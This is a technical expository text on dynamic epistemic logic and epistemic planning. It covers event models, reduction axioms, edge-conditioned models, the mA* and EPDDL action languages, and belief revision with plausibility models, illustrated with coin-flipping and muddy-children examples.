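Some actions leave several agents with different mistaken views. Baltag and colleagues describe an example whose event model needs four events. Three children, A, B and C, can see one another's faces but not their own. A and B are muddy, and everyone knows that at least one child is. While C pretends to sleep, A and B whisper to each other that neither knows whether he or she is muddy. C thinks she heard whispering but can't be sure, and A and B do not suspect that she is awake.

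| Event | A's and B's arrows lead to | C's arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| 1: whispering, C awake (actual) | 3 | 1, 2 |
| 2: silence, C awake | 4 | 1, 2 |
| 3: whispering, C asleep | 3 | 4 |
| 4: silence, C asleep | 4 | 4 |

There are seven possible arrangements of mud, so the update has 28 pairs to check. Only five of the seven arrangements allow A and B to whisper truthfully that neither knows, which rules out four pairs and leaves 24 worlds.

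Few people would draw that structure correctly by hand. The four-event model is much smaller, and the update produces the full structure from it mechanically. But writing the event model is not easy either. For another variant, in which A and B can see that C suspects them, Baltag and colleagues say that their model was the last of several versions, and that a plausible expectation about its outcome turned out to be wrong. Planners therefore need shorter ways of describing actions from which a program can generate the event model.

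### From announcements to event models

Jan Plaza published the first dynamic epistemic logic in 1989. It covered only public announcements, which it modelled by deleting worlds. In 1997 Jelle Gerbrandy and Willem Groeneveld, working independently, developed a similar logic that also covered private announcements to part of a group. In their logic, outsiders did not consider it possible that anybody had learned anything. The announcements did not have to be true, so agents could acquire false beliefs. Hans van Ditmarsch, inspired by their work, developed a logic for games such as Clue, in which players hide information but never deceive one another.

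Baltag, Moss and Solecki presented event models at a conference in 1998. Earlier logics had dealt with particular kinds of announcement, whereas event models could also represent suspicion, deception and groundless suspicion, where nothing happens but someone thinks something did. Their approach became dominant, and many researchers now call it dynamic epistemic logic. Baltag, Moss and Solecki's *Logics for Epistemic Actions* (2022), intended as the journal version, dates mostly from 2004 but did not appear online until March 2022.

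The original event models had no postconditions, so an action could not change any facts. Baltag and colleagues only sketched, with an example, how postconditions might be added. Van Benthem, van Eijck and Kooi worked out a full logic with changes of fact in 2006, and van Ditmarsch and Kooi followed in 2008. Planning could hardly have used event models without postconditions, since most actions in a classical planning problem only change facts.

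### Rewriting the future as the present

A planner often has to determine whether a formula will be true after an action. It can build the new structure and check the formula there, or it can use equivalences called *reduction axioms* to translate the question into one about the current state.

The formula [A, e] φ means "if e can occur now, φ will be true afterwards". Van Ditmarsch and Kooi give the following main axioms for event models with postconditions.

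| Formula about the state after the action | Equivalent formula |
|---|---|
| [A, e] p, for an atom p | pre(e) → post(e)(p) |
| [A, e] ¬φ | pre(e) → ¬[A, e] φ |
| [A, e] (φ ∧ ψ) | [A, e] φ ∧ [A, e] ψ |
| [A, e] □i φ | pre(e) → □i [A, f] φ for every event f to which i has an arrow from e |

The last axiom restates the rule for arrows. Agent i's beliefs after event e depend on what i now believes about the effects of every event i would confuse with e.

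In the peek example, we can use the axioms to check whether Bob will believe that the coin shows heads after Anne looks and sees heads. Bob's arrows from e1 lead to e1 and e2, so the last axiom gives the second line below. The axiom for atoms then gives the third.

1. [Peek, e1] □Bob h
2. h → (□Bob [Peek, e1] h ∧ □Bob [Peek, e2] h)
3. h → (□Bob (h → h) ∧ □Bob (¬h → h))
4. h → □Bob h

The fourth line follows by ordinary logic, because Bob trivially believes h → h, and ¬h → h is equivalent to h. The final formula contains no reference to the peek. It means that if the coin shows heads, Bob will believe so afterwards only if he already does, so he learns nothing about the coin from watching Anne look. At w1 he does not believe it, so he will not believe it after the peek either, as the product update also showed. The same calculation for Anne ends in h → □Anne (h → h), which is always true,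 so whenever the coin shows heads, she will believe so after peeking.

Each application of an axiom moves [A, e] further into the formula until it reaches the atoms and disappears. Baltag and colleagues prove that this process always ends, so every formula about updates that doesn't involve common knowledge is equivalent to one with no updates in it. In principle, a planner could therefore work backwards from its goal, which planning researchers call regression. But the formulas can become long, because each time the rewriting passes a belief operator, it makes one copy for each event the agent considers possible. With two events that nobody can tell apart, a belief of depth 3 produces eight copies.

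The axioms also let a planner combine two actions into one. The events of the combined action are pairs (e, f), and the precondition of each pair is pre(e) ∧ [A, e] pre(f), which holds when e can occur now and f can occur after it. If Anne peeks and then makes her announcement, the pair (e2, e3) is impossible because she would have to see tails and then truthfully announce heads. Only (e1, e3) remains, with a precondition equivalent to h, so the two actions together have the same effect as a public announcement of heads at the start.

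Common knowledge is harder to rewrite. Baltag and colleagues prove that some formulas about what is common knowledge after an announcement have no equivalent without the announcement. Van Eijck's *Dynamic Epistemic Logics* describes a remedy that makes the rewriting possible again for public announcements. An announcement of φ deletes the worlds where φ is false, so ψ is common knowledge afterwards if it is true at the end of every path that stays among the φ worlds. The ordinary operator C covers every path and cannot be restricted to these, so the remedy adds a *relativised* operator C(φ, ψ) that covers only paths through φ worlds.

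Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi avoid reduction axioms. Their proof system tracks the sequence of events directly and proves exactly the formulas that are valid when agents have knowledge and actions do not change facts.

### What an update preserves

If two epistemic states are bisimilar, applying the same action to both gives bisimilar results. The new bisimulation links (w, e) to (w′, e) whenever the original links w to w′. Linked worlds satisfy the same formulas, so e can occur at both or at neither, and when it occurs, the atoms have the same values in both resulting worlds. Any arrow from (w, e) combines an arrow from w with an arrow from e. The original bisimulation gives a matching arrow from w′, which combines with the same arrow from e to give a matching arrow from (w′, e).

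A planner can therefore replace a structure with its smallest bisimilar version at any point in a plan without affecting what happens later. This is useful because updates often create duplicate worlds. In one of van Ditmarsch and Kooi's examples, Anne looks at the coin and may also use sleight of hand to make sure it shows tails. Bob sees her look and knows she may have done this. There are three possible events: Anne sees heads and leaves the coin, sees tails and leaves it, or makes it show tails. Updating w1 and w2 with these events produces four worlds, one with heads and three with tails. The three tails worlds are bisimilar because in each of them Anne knows that the coin shows tails, and Bob considers both heads and tails possible. The smallest version has two worlds and the same arrows as after an ordinary peek.

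Event models can also be simplified. Baltag and colleagues show that bisimilar event models, whose matching events have equal preconditions, have the same effects. Event models can also have the same effects without being bisimilar. For example, a single event with precondition ⊤ that changes nothing is equivalent to a pair of events with preconditions h and ¬h that also change nothing, if nobody can tell the two apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *More on action models and the Logic of Epistemic Actions* discusses action emulation, a broader notion of equivalence meant for such cases.

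The current state places few limits on what an update can do. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi prove that for almost any two finite epistemic states, some event model turns the first into the second. If every agent considers the actual world possible, the construction has two stages. First, a public announcement describes the actual world so completely that only one world is left. Then a second event model, with the same shape as the target structure, uses its postconditions to set the facts in each new world. So any consistent formula could become true, whatever the agents believe now, provided that their present beliefs are consistent. Planning is still difficult because a planner can use only the actions that the problem supplies.

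Updating an S5 structure with an event model whose arrows also satisfy the S5 conditions always gives another S5 structure. Each pair has an arrow to itself, because its world and its event both do. For the Euclidean property, suppose arrows lead from (w, e) to (v, f) and to (u, g). Then arrows lead from v to u and from f to g, so one leads from (v, f) to (u, g). Agents who start with knowledge and observe only S5 actions therefore never acquire false beliefs. The peek and the announcement are S5 actions. The secret turn is not, because Bob has no arrow from e4 to itself, and that missing arrow makes him wrong about the coin.

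KD45 does not have the same guarantee. Van Eijck traces the difference to the form of the conditions. The S5 conditions require certain arrows between worlds that are still present, whereas seriality requires that a world exist for an arrow to reach. If Bob's only arrow from w leads to v and his only arrow from e leads to f, then his only possible arrow from (w, e) leads to (v, f). That pair does not exist when f's precondition is false at v, so Bob has no arrows from (w, e). This happens at step 4, when he opens the box and sees tails.

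## How are event models written for a whole planning domain?

The event model for the secret turn has an arrow representing Bob's belief that nothing is happening. That is right for step 3 of the coin story, but if Bob were watching, a planner using the same model would wrongly predict that he still believes the coin shows heads. *Seeing is Believing* (Bolander 2014) points out the same fault in a straightforward formalisation of the marble story. Even if Sally never leaves the room, the event model for moving the marble gives her a false belief, because its list of who observes the move is fixed.

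### One action, eight event models

Suppose Carla and Dan are also in the room when Anne turns the coin. Each of the three onlookers is either watching or not, so there are 2³ = 8 cases. Each case needs its own event model, even though Anne does the same thing to the coin every time. If any of the four people may turn the coin, the modeller needs 4 × 8 = 32 models.

When Anne peeks at the coin, each of the three onlookers may see the coin too, see only that she is looking, or notice nothing, which makes 3³ = 27 cases. With *n* onlookers, there are 3ⁿ cases for peeking and 2ⁿ for turning the coin.

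The modeller could instead write one large event model for turning the coin, with a separate "Anne turns the coin" event for each group of watchers. The precondition of each event would state who is watching. Including the "nothing happens" event, the model would have nine events for four people and 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 events for *n* agents, as Bolander notes. Researchers have developed shorter notations in which the modeller states the conditions under which each agent observes an action.

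### Arrows with conditions

Bolander's solution is the *edge-conditioned event model*, which attaches a formula to each arrow. With these formulas, where b means "Bob is looking at Anne", the turn of the coin needs only the two events it had before. Bolander's chapter *Seeing is believing* (2018) is a later version of the same work.

| Event | Precondition | Change of fact | Anne's arrows lead to | Bob's arrows lead to |
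|---|---|---|---|---|
| e4: Anne turns the coin (actual) | ⊤ | h takes the value of ¬h | e4 | e4 if b, e5 if ¬b |
| e5: nothing happens | ⊤ | none | e5 | e5 |

The only change to product update is that agent i has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) if i has an arrow from w to v and the condition on i's arrow from e to f is true at w. If b is false at w5, where the secret turn begins, the result is the same as before. If b is true there, Bob's arrow from the new actual world leads back to that world, so he knows that the coin shows tails. Carla and Dan each need a similar pair of conditions, but no further events.

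The update checks the condition at every world, which matters when Anne is wrong about Bob. Suppose Bob has his back to Anne and she believes he can't see her, but he is watching in a mirror. The state before the turn has two worlds, both with heads up. Bob is looking in the actual world, m1, but not in m2. Anne's arrows from both worlds lead to m2, while Bob's lead from each world to itself. After Anne turns the coin, three worlds are reachable.

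| World | Coin | Anne's arrow leads to | Bob's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (m1, e4), actual | tails | (m2, e4) | (m1, e4) |
| (m2, e4) | tails | (m2, e4) | (m2, e5) |
| (m2, e5) | heads | (m2, e5) | (m2, e5) |

Bob knows that the coin shows tails. Anne's arrow followed by Bob's leads to a heads world, so Anne wrongly believes that Bob believes the coin shows heads. Bolander works through a story of the same form, in which John peeks through a window while Mary moves his chocolate, and proves that no ordinary event model with two events gives the right result. The smallest one that does has three events, and its arrows already contain Mary's mistake about John, so the modeller would have to work out that mistake before writing the model.

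Bolander wanted modellers to be able to match each step of a story to an action without ingenuity. He therefore defines a generic action do(i, φ), in which agent i makes φ true and the conditions on the arrows are atoms of the form "j sees i". The secret turn is do(Anne, ¬h) in a state where "Bob sees Anne" is false. A second generic action changes who sees whom, for example when Sally leaves the room. Four such actions are enough to model the whole marble story.

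These generic actions rely on the simplifying assumptions that anyone who sees Anne sees everything she does, and that anyone watching Bob notices when he starts or stops watching somebody else. Bolander acknowledges that the second assumption can fail in complicated situations. The framework also doesn't model lies, which many false-belief tests involve.

The modeller must also be careful about what agents believe about their own attention. Suppose Bob is looking but considers it possible that he is not, so his arrows connect a world where he is looking (b) and a world where he is not (¬b) in both directions. After the turn, his arrows from the actual world lead to two tails worlds, so he believes tails. He was not looking in one of these worlds, and his arrows from that world lead to heads worlds. He therefore believes tails without believing that he believes it, which violates positive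 introspection.

A second condition, checked at the world the arrow leads to, prevents this. If Bob's arrow from e4 to itself also requires b there, he learns from seeing the turn that he was looking. *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)* (Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl, 2025) adds such *target conditions* to Bolander's original *source conditions*. In its example, Ann reads a job applicant's CV and pays attention to the publications but not to the contributions to diversity. She learns about the publications, and that she paid attention to them, but nothing about the rest.

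Event models with conditions on their arrows can express the same updates as ordinary ones, but can be exponentially smaller. To convert an edge-conditioned model into an ordinary one, Belardinelli and colleagues split each event into copies, one for each consistent combination of true and false conditions, and add that combination to the copy's precondition. They prove that when a single fact is revealed to *n* agents, who may or may not be paying attention, the edge-conditioned model grows in proportion to *n*, while any equivalent ordinary model has at least 2ⁿ events. Each possible set of attentive agents needs its own event, because only the inattentive agents may have arrows to events that leave the fact in doubt. Converting an ordinary model into an edge-conditioned one increases its size by at most a constant factor.

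### Declaring the observers in mA∗

Edge-conditioned models still require somebody to choose events and arrows, unless one of Bolander's generic actions fits. In the action language mA∗, the modeller writes short statements about each action and a program generates the event model. Baral and colleagues called an earlier version mA+ in 2015, and published mA∗ in 2022. The turn of the coin takes four statements:

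- turn **causes** ¬h **if** h
- turn **causes** h **if** ¬h
- Anne **observes** turn
- Bob **observes** turn **if** b

Describing Anne's peek takes three statements, "peek **determines** h", "Anne **observes** peek" and "Bob **aware of** peek **if** b". An announcement is described with **announces**, and a sixth form, **executable**, gives an action's precondition. The statements sort agents into three classes, those who observe an action, those who are only aware of it, and those covered by neither kind of statement, who are oblivious to it.

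| Kind of action | Full observers | Partial observers | Oblivious agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a fact | Notice the change | None | Think nothing is happening |
| Sensing | Learn the result | Learn only that the full observers know the result | Think nothing is happening |
| Announcement | Learn what the speaker announces | Learn only that the full observers know whether it is true | Think nothing is happening |

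To generate the event model, the program checks the conditions at the actual world and puts each agent in a class. It then creates two events for the turn, e4 and e5. Full observers have arrows from each event to itself, and oblivious agents have arrows from both events to e5. If Bob is not looking, the result is the event model for step 3. The same four statements cover the case where he is looking, and each extra onlooker requires one more statement.

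But the program checks the conditions only at the actual world, so the original mA∗ gives the wrong answer in the mirror example. Since b is true at the actual world, the program makes Bob a full observer. His arrow from e4 then leads back to e4 in every world, including the one Anne believes she is in, where he isn't looking. Anne ends up believing that Bob believes tails, although she is sure he could not see her.

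Buckingham, Scheutz and colleagues (2024), in *Action Language mA∗ with Higher-Order Action Observability*, correct this by checking the conditions at every world. Their program creates one "turn" event for each group of observers that occurs somewhere in the current structure, with a precondition that specifies who is watching. The mirror example gets three events: a turn with b as its precondition, a turn with ¬b, and "nothing happens". The result is the three-world structure in the table above. With four people there could be nine events, but only if all eight groups of watchers occur in the structure. The modeller writes the same statements as before. Buckingham and colleagues also mention a 2022 proposal by Pham and colleagues that keeps two events by putting conditions on the arrows.

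Under the corrected rules, an announcement no longer always becomes common knowledge among everyone who hears it. In an example from Buckingham and colleagues, A learns p from a phone call that B is secretly monitoring. Both then know p, but A believes B does not know whether p is true.

Buckingham and colleagues leave open whether their method preserves KD45 beliefs, but it does not always do so. If Bob is looking but unsure whether he is looking, his arrows in the generated model are the same as under the source conditions, and positive introspection fails again. As with source conditions, the modeller can avoid this by ensuring that agents are always right about whether they themselves are watching.

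The language also has no class for an agent who suspects that an action may have happened, so a modeller cannot describe Bob wondering whether Anne has looked at the coin. Announcements must be true. In Buckingham and colleagues' version, no formula in a statement may contain a belief operator, so Anne can announce that the coin lies heads up but not that Bob does not know which way it lies. The modeller must also check that no two statements contradict each other, for example by making Bob both a full and a partial observer in the same world.

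### EPDDL

Classical planners share a standard input language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Most epistemic planners had their own language or none, which made them hard to compare. *E-PDDL* (2021) was an early attempt at a common language, designed with two planners in mind. One, RP-MEP, converts problems into classical planning, and its own language requires the modeller to list every effect of an action. The other, EFP, works with full epistemic states.

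The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language (EPDDL) of Burigana and Fabiano is based on *abstract event models*, whose arrows belong to *observability types*, such as "fully observant" or "oblivious", instead of particular agents. Each agent has a condition for each type, and exactly one of these conditions must be true in any situation. Before an update, the planner finds each agent's type in the current state and gives the agent that type's arrows. Any ordinary event model can be written this way by making one type for each group of agents with identical arrows.

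PDDL divides a planning task into a problem and a domain. EPDDL adds a third part, the *action type library*.

| Part | What it contains | In the coin example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Agents, objects, initial state and goal | The four people, a coin with heads up, and the goal that it shows tails while Bob believes heads |
| Domain | Predicates, events and actions | What turning the coin does, and who sees it |
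| Library | Patterns of events and arrows | "Some agents see what happens and the others think nothing happens" |

For the turn of the coin, the central parts of the library and the domain could look like this:

```
; In the library
(:action-type unseen-by-some
  :events (?act ?idle)
  :observability-types (Watching Oblivious)
  :relations
    (Watching  (:and (?act ?act)  (?idle ?idle))
     Oblivious (:and (?act ?idle) (?idle ?idle)))
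  :designated (?act))

; In the domain
(:event flip :effects (iff (not (heads)) (heads)))
(:event nothing)

(:action turn
  :parameters (?i - agent)
  :action-type (unseen-by-some (flip) (nothing))
  :observability-conditions (:and
    (?i Watching)
    (:forall (?j - agent | (/= ?j ?i))
      (?j if (looking ?j) Watching else Oblivious))))
```

The library entry describes two events and the arrows between them, without mentioning coins or people. The domain supplies "flip" and "nothing" as the two events. It then classes whoever turns the coin as watching, and everyone else as watching if they are looking and oblivious if not. Another domain could use the same pattern for a father hiding a present.

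The "iff" in the flip event means heads is up afterwards exactly when it was not up before. PDDL users might instead write two "when" effects, one for each side of the coin. Under the definitions in Burigana and Fabiano's guide, these effects would always leave tails up, because they are combined by joining the conditions for each atom with "and", and here the combined condition is never true.

A library can also define a fragment of DEL, a restricted class of planning problems. The library lists the permitted patterns of events and arrows, and its *requirements* specify which other features are allowed, such as belief operators in preconditions or actions that change facts. For example, one library in the guide permits only public actions and actions that some agents see without learning the outcome. No action in that fragment can go entirely unnoticed, so Anne could not turn the coin secretly.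 A problem with no stated requirements belongs to a minimal fragment that allows only public announcements of atoms or conjunctions of atoms. Researchers can compare planners on problems from a fragment that all the planners support.

Burigana and Fabiano also provide a toolkit called *plank*. It parses EPDDL files and checks them for errors, such as an agent with two observability conditions or none. It then *grounds* the task by replacing variables with particular agents and objects. In the coin example, this turns the one description of "turn" into four actions, one for each person who might turn the coin, instead of the 32 event models counted earlier. Plank can export the result in JSON, a common data format, so planner developers do not have to write their own EPDDL parser.

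Plank can't detect when an arrow in a library pattern points to the wrong event. The modeller also has to write separate actions for people starting or stopping looking, and decide who notices those actions.

EPDDL has the same difficulty with mistaken beliefs about observers as the original mA∗. An agent's type depends on the state as a whole, so in the mirror example Bob counts as watching even in the world where Anne thinks he is not. The modeller has to anticipate Anne's mistake, and can then get the right result by adding a pattern with three events to the library: a turn that Bob sees, a turn that he does not see, and one in which nothing happens. Anne's arrow from the first event leads to the second, and Bob's arrow from the second leads to the third.

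The definition of types also does not cover states in which the planner is unsure who is looking. If Bob is looking in one designated world but not in another, neither "Bob is looking" nor its negation is true in the state, so Bob has no type and the update is undefined.

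## What happens when an agent observes something it had ruled out?

At the end of step 3, the coin shows tails in the actual world w6. Anne's arrow from w6 leads back to w6, but Bob's leads to w7, where the coin still shows heads. Bob now opens the box in front of Anne, and both see the coin.

| Event | Precondition | Change of fact | Anne's arrows lead to | Bob's arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
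| e6: they see tails (actual) | ¬h | none | e6 | e6 |
| e7: they see heads | h | none | e7 | e7 |

| Pair | Is the precondition true? | New world |
|---|---|---|
| (w6, e6) | Yes, ¬h is true at w6 | w8, tails (actual) |
| (w6, e7) | No, h is false at w6 | none |
| (w7, e6) | No, ¬h is false at w7 | none |
| (w7, e7) | Yes, h is true at w7 | w9, heads |

Bob's only arrow from w6 leads to w7, and his only arrow from e6 leads to e6. Any arrow he had from w8 would therefore lead to (w7, e6), which does not exist, so he has none. Because he can reach no world where a formula is false, he now believes every formula, including that the coin shows tails and that it shows heads. Anne, whose arrow from w8 leads back to w8, believes that Bob believes all this.

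Bob has no arrow from w8, and an arrow from (w8, e) requires one, so his beliefs stay inconsistent for the rest of the plan, whatever he sees or hears.

### Why belief collapses and knowledge does not

*Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) points out that product update keeps arrows transitive and Euclidean, so seriality is the only KD45 condition that can fail. Agent i keeps an arrow from (w, e) exactly when ◇i pre(f) is true at w for some event f to which i has an arrow from e. This means i must have considered it possible that such an event could happen. At w6 the relevant formula, ◇Bob ¬h, is false.

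The problem arises because Bob has no arrow to the actual world in the state. If his arrows satisfied the S5 conditions, he would have one, and a true observation could never delete it. Restricting the event models does not help, since the event model for step 4 satisfies even the S5 conditions.

A planner that ignores the problem will find absurd plans. Suppose its goal is for Bob to believe that a parcel is at the first post office. Showing him the coin achieves this, because he then believes everything. The planner could require consistent beliefs in the goal, or reject any action that would leave an agent without arrows, but then no plan could correct Bob's mistake by letting him look. Lying has the same limit. It can plant a false belief in someone with no opinion, but someone who already believes the opposite ends up believing everything, as Bob does. Fabiano counts lies, misconceptions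 and trust among the things that a general epistemic planner should handle.

Van Benthem and Smets (2015) write in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change* that Johan van Benthem pointed out the problem around 2005. They dismiss some of the fixes still in use as ad hoc and recommend a richer kind of model.

### Ranking the possibilities

In a *plausibility model*, each agent has two relations in place of its arrows.

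- **Indistinguishability**, written ∼i, divides the worlds into groups that agent i cannot tell apart, as S5 arrows do.
- **Plausibility**, written ≤i, ranks worlds. w ≤i v means that i finds w at least as plausible as v. Any two worlds in a group are comparable, and every non-empty set of them has at least one most plausible member.

An agent *knows* what is true at every world in its group and *believes* what is true at the most plausible worlds in the group. A false belief now means that the agent ranks the actual world below others, but that world is still in the group, so the agent can revise its belief to match it.

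Event models get the same two relations. The product consists of the same pairs as before, and an agent can't distinguish two pairs if it can distinguish neither their worlds nor their events. *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision* (Baltag and Smets, 2008) introduced the *action-priority update*, which ranks these pairs by giving new information priority over earlier expectations. If w and v are comparable, agent i ranks (w, e) ahead of (v, f) when it finds e strictly more plausible than f. When it finds e and f equally plausible, the pairs keep the old order of w and v.

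The revised ending of the coin story starts from w5, where everyone knows that the coin shows heads. When Anne secretly turns the coin, Bob cannot distinguish "Anne turns the coin" (e4) from "nothing happens" (e5), but he finds e5 more plausible. So w6 (tails) and w7 (heads) are in the same group for Bob, and he ranks w7 first. He therefore believes, but does not know, that the coin shows heads.

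When the box is open, both agents can distinguish e6 from e7, and neither event is more plausible than the other. The new worlds are w8 and w9 again. Bob can tell them apart, so his group at w8 contains only w8. He believes that the coin shows tails and that Anne knows this.

The repair works for any true observation because the actual world and the actual event are always in the agent's group, so the pair they form always survives. Bolander and Grosinger prove in *Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models* that updating a plausibility model always produces another plausibility model, which earlier papers had only assumed.

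The ranking can still lead Bob to the wrong explanation. Suppose he thinks it possible but implausible that Anne lied in step 2. After step 3 there are four possible histories, which the action-priority rule ranks as follows.

| Bob's ranking | What Anne did | Coin now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told the truth, left the coin alone | heads |
| 2 | Lied, left the coin alone | tails |
| 3 (actual) | Told the truth, turned the coin | tails |
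| 4 | Lied, turned the coin | heads |

When Bob sees tails, the second and third histories remain, and he concludes that Anne lied. The rule compares the latest events first, so however unlikely he considers a lie, he stops trusting her announcement rather than accept that she touched the coin afterwards. He is right about the coin but wrong about Anne, which matters if the model records who has lied and the plan depends on him believing her next announcement.

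### Planning for the expected outcome

*Don't Plan for the Unexpected* (Andersen, Bolander and Jensen, 2013) uses plausibility models to plan for a single agent. In its example, a woman stands at the top of an unlit stairwell and wants to reach the basement unharmed. She will probably trip if she goes down in the dark. A light switch is beside her, and she believes, but does not know, that the bulb works.

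After each action, the worlds fall into groups that the agent will be able to tell apart, and each group is a possible outcome. Andersen and colleagues define four kinds of plan, which differ in the outcomes where the goal must hold.

| Kind of plan | The goal holds in |
|---|---|
| Strong | Every possible outcome |
| Strong plausibility | Every most plausible outcome |
| Weak plausibility | At least one most plausible outcome |
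| Weak | At least one possible outcome |

Going straight down in the dark is a weak plan, since she might be lucky. No strong plan exists, because the bulb may be broken. Most people would flick the switch and then go down, which is a strong plausibility plan. If she can also replace the bulb, she has a strong but longer plan. She flicks the switch, and if no light comes on, she switches the power off, changes the bulb and switches the power on again before going down.

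A planner that considers only the most plausible outcomes has less to compute, but it has no instructions for the other outcomes and must plan again if one of them occurs.

This kind of planning needs both relations. The agent cannot tell the outcomes apart while she is planning but will be able to afterwards, as with the father's trip to the first post office. She already finds one outcome more plausible than the other, so the ranking has to compare worlds in different groups.

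Bolander and Grosinger keep the same separation with several agents. Hanna is about to put what she thinks is sugar into her coffee, but her robot, Rob, knows that the dispenser contains salt. Rob can work out that she expects pouring and sipping to delight her, but that they will disgust her. Telling her about the salt moves the salt world ahead of the sugar world in her ranking, and she then foresees the disgust. If she is also wrong about the colour of the car behind her house, Rob need not correct her, because that mistake is harmless. Rob must speak before she tastes the coffee, since afterwards she will know about the salt anyway.

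### Rules for changing one's mind

Philosophers and computer scientists had studied belief revision for decades before planners needed it. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the *AGM postulates*, a list of conditions on how a rational agent should take in new information. In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added four more, DP1 to DP4, for an agent that revises its beliefs repeatedly. Both sets of postulates concern a single agent.

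*A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) adapts all eight AGM postulates, the four DP postulates and the later Independence postulate to the multi-agent setting. The state is a single Kripke structure, and the new information is that some agent i comes to believe φ, where φ contains no belief operators.

| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Afterwards, i believes φ |
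| Vacuity | If i had not ruled φ out, i keeps its old beliefs and draws the consequences of adding φ |
| Consistency 1 | If φ is consistent, so are i's beliefs afterwards |
| Consistency 2 | If φ is consistent, no other agent's beliefs become inconsistent |
| DP2 | If a later belief contradicts an earlier one, the result is as if the earlier one had never arrived |
| Independence | An adopted belief survives a later revision, unless that revision alone would have led the agent to believe the opposite |

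By these standards, ordinary product update meets Success in step 4, since Bob believes that the coin shows tails, but it violates Consistency 1.

Thielscher and Son define three revision operators of their own rather than testing existing planners. All three ensure that an agent in Bob's position ends up with consistent beliefs.

- **Full meet** deletes the worlds where φ is false, if i considers φ possible. Otherwise it discards everyone's beliefs, starts again from total ignorance and adds φ. It satisfies all the AGM postulates but fails DP2 and Independence.
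- **Delete or change** also deletes worlds if i considers φ possible. Otherwise it changes the facts in each world that i considers possible, just enough to make φ true. It satisfies the AGM postulates, but DP1 and DP2 only under extra conditions.
- **Always change** never deletes a world. It changes the facts in every world that i considers possible, much as a belief database overwrites an old entry. Thielscher and Son state that it satisfies every postulate, provided that the rule for changing the facts does.

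Full meet is drastic. In step 4, it would make Anne forget how the coin lies because Bob had been wrong about it.

A small example shows how the other two differ. Bob believes two coins lie the same way up, but he doesn't know which way. Someone tells him the first coin shows heads, and later corrects this to tails.

| Method | After "heads" | After the correction | If he hears only "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|
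| Full meet | Both heads | First tails, second unknown | Both tails |
| Delete or change | Both heads | First tails, second heads | Both tails |
| Always change | First heads, second unknown | First tails, second unknown | First tails, second unknown |
| Plausibility model | Both heads | Both tails | Both tails |

DP2 requires the last two columns to agree, but they differ for full meet and for "delete or change". They agree for "always change", but Bob never infers how the second coin landed. The operator turns the world with two tails into one with heads and tails, which destroys his belief that the coins match. This appears to violate Vacuity, despite the theorem. A plausibility model gives the right result in every column if each statement only reorders the worlds, because the world with two tails then stays in the model.

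The postulates also constrain only beliefs of depth 1. If we apply "always change" to Bob in step 4, he believes the coin shows tails, but he also believes that he believes it shows heads. The event model updates the worlds that Bob considers possible, but his arrows from those worlds lead to unchanged copies of the old worlds. Thielscher and Son leave postulates for nested beliefs to future work.

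### Giving up a belief without adopting another

Sometimes an agent should drop a belief without adopting the opposite one. In Belardinelli and Zhang's example, Alice believes that she locked her office, and Bob tells her that the door might be open. She should now have no opinion about whether it is locked. Dropping a belief like this is called *contraction*. An ordinary event model cannot contract beliefs about plain facts, because product update never gives an agent a possibility that it had excluded.

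Plausibility models can't do it either. Alice would have to find "open" and "locked" equally plausible, but she started out ranking "locked" strictly first. Under the action-priority rule, two world-event pairs tie only if both their worlds and their events tie, so an event can preserve or reverse her ranking but can't produce a tie. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that no plausibility event model has the required effect.

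Their own operator works on ordinary Kripke structures and needs no ranking. When someone announces that φ might be false, every agent who believes φ at a world gets new arrows from that world to every world where φ is false, and nobody else's arrows change.

Suppose someone says "it might show tails" just before Bob opens the box. Bob believes h at both w6 and w7, so the announcement gives him arrows from both to w6, the only tails world. He now considers both heads and tails possible. If he then looks and sees tails, his new arrow to w6 remains after the update, and he ends up with the correct belief. These two steps follow the classic *Levi identity*, which van Benthem and Smets describe: an agent revises by φ by first giving up ¬φ and then adding φ.

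One drawback of using this operator as a general method is that the agent may lose unrelated beliefs. Alice may also believe that there is a department meeting this afternoon. Because the operator adds every world where the door is open, including those with no meeting, she stops believing that there is one. Belardinelli and Zhang therefore define generalised event models, in which a second set of arrows specifies which possibilities an event introduces. The modeller can then preserve Alice's belief about the meeting, or represent Bob speaking to her privately while a colleague is distracted.

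The other is that agents can become unsure what they themselves believe. In the coin story, Anne also believes h at w7, so she too gets an arrow from w7 to w6. At w7 she now has no opinion about the coin, but she considers it possible that she believes it shows tails, which violates negative introspection. Belardinelli and Zhang do not know which generalised event models avoid such results.

### The price of keeping alternatives

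Plausibility models are therefore the most complete repair, but they store possibilities that agents consider implausible. Suppose everyone knows that ten coins show heads, and Anne secretly turns them over one by one. With ordinary event models, two worlds are reachable at the end, the actual one and one where all ten coins still show heads, as Bob believes. A plausibility model keeps a world for every set of coins that Anne may have turned over, 1,024 in all. The planner can't discard the implausible ones, because Bob may look at any coin next.

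Some results weaken this objection. Andersen and colleagues show that with one agent, indistinguishable worlds with the same facts are always equivalent, so a group of indistinguishable worlds never needs more than 2ⁿ members for *n* atoms. Bolander and Grosinger prove that a robot can find a relevant announcement, if there is one, in time polynomial in the size of the updated model, though this can still be slow when that model is huge.

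It is also unclear who should supply the rankings. Thielscher and Son contrast their operators with plausibility models because a plausibility model already contains a policy for how each agent will change its mind. For simple deceptions, the ranking requires no new information. The modeller of step 3 has already decided that Bob thinks nothing is happening, so they can rank the event in which nothing happens first and the secret turn second. Ranking is harder when several unlikely explanations compete, such as a lie and a sleight of hand. Baltag and Smets show that their update can imitate many different revision policies, but somebody still has to choose one by designing the event model. Guillaume Aucher proposed numerical degrees of belief in 2003, which would let a planner weigh an unlikely lie against an unlikely turn of the coin, but the modeller would then have to estimate the numbers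 for every agent.

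## Can a program always determine whether a plan exists?

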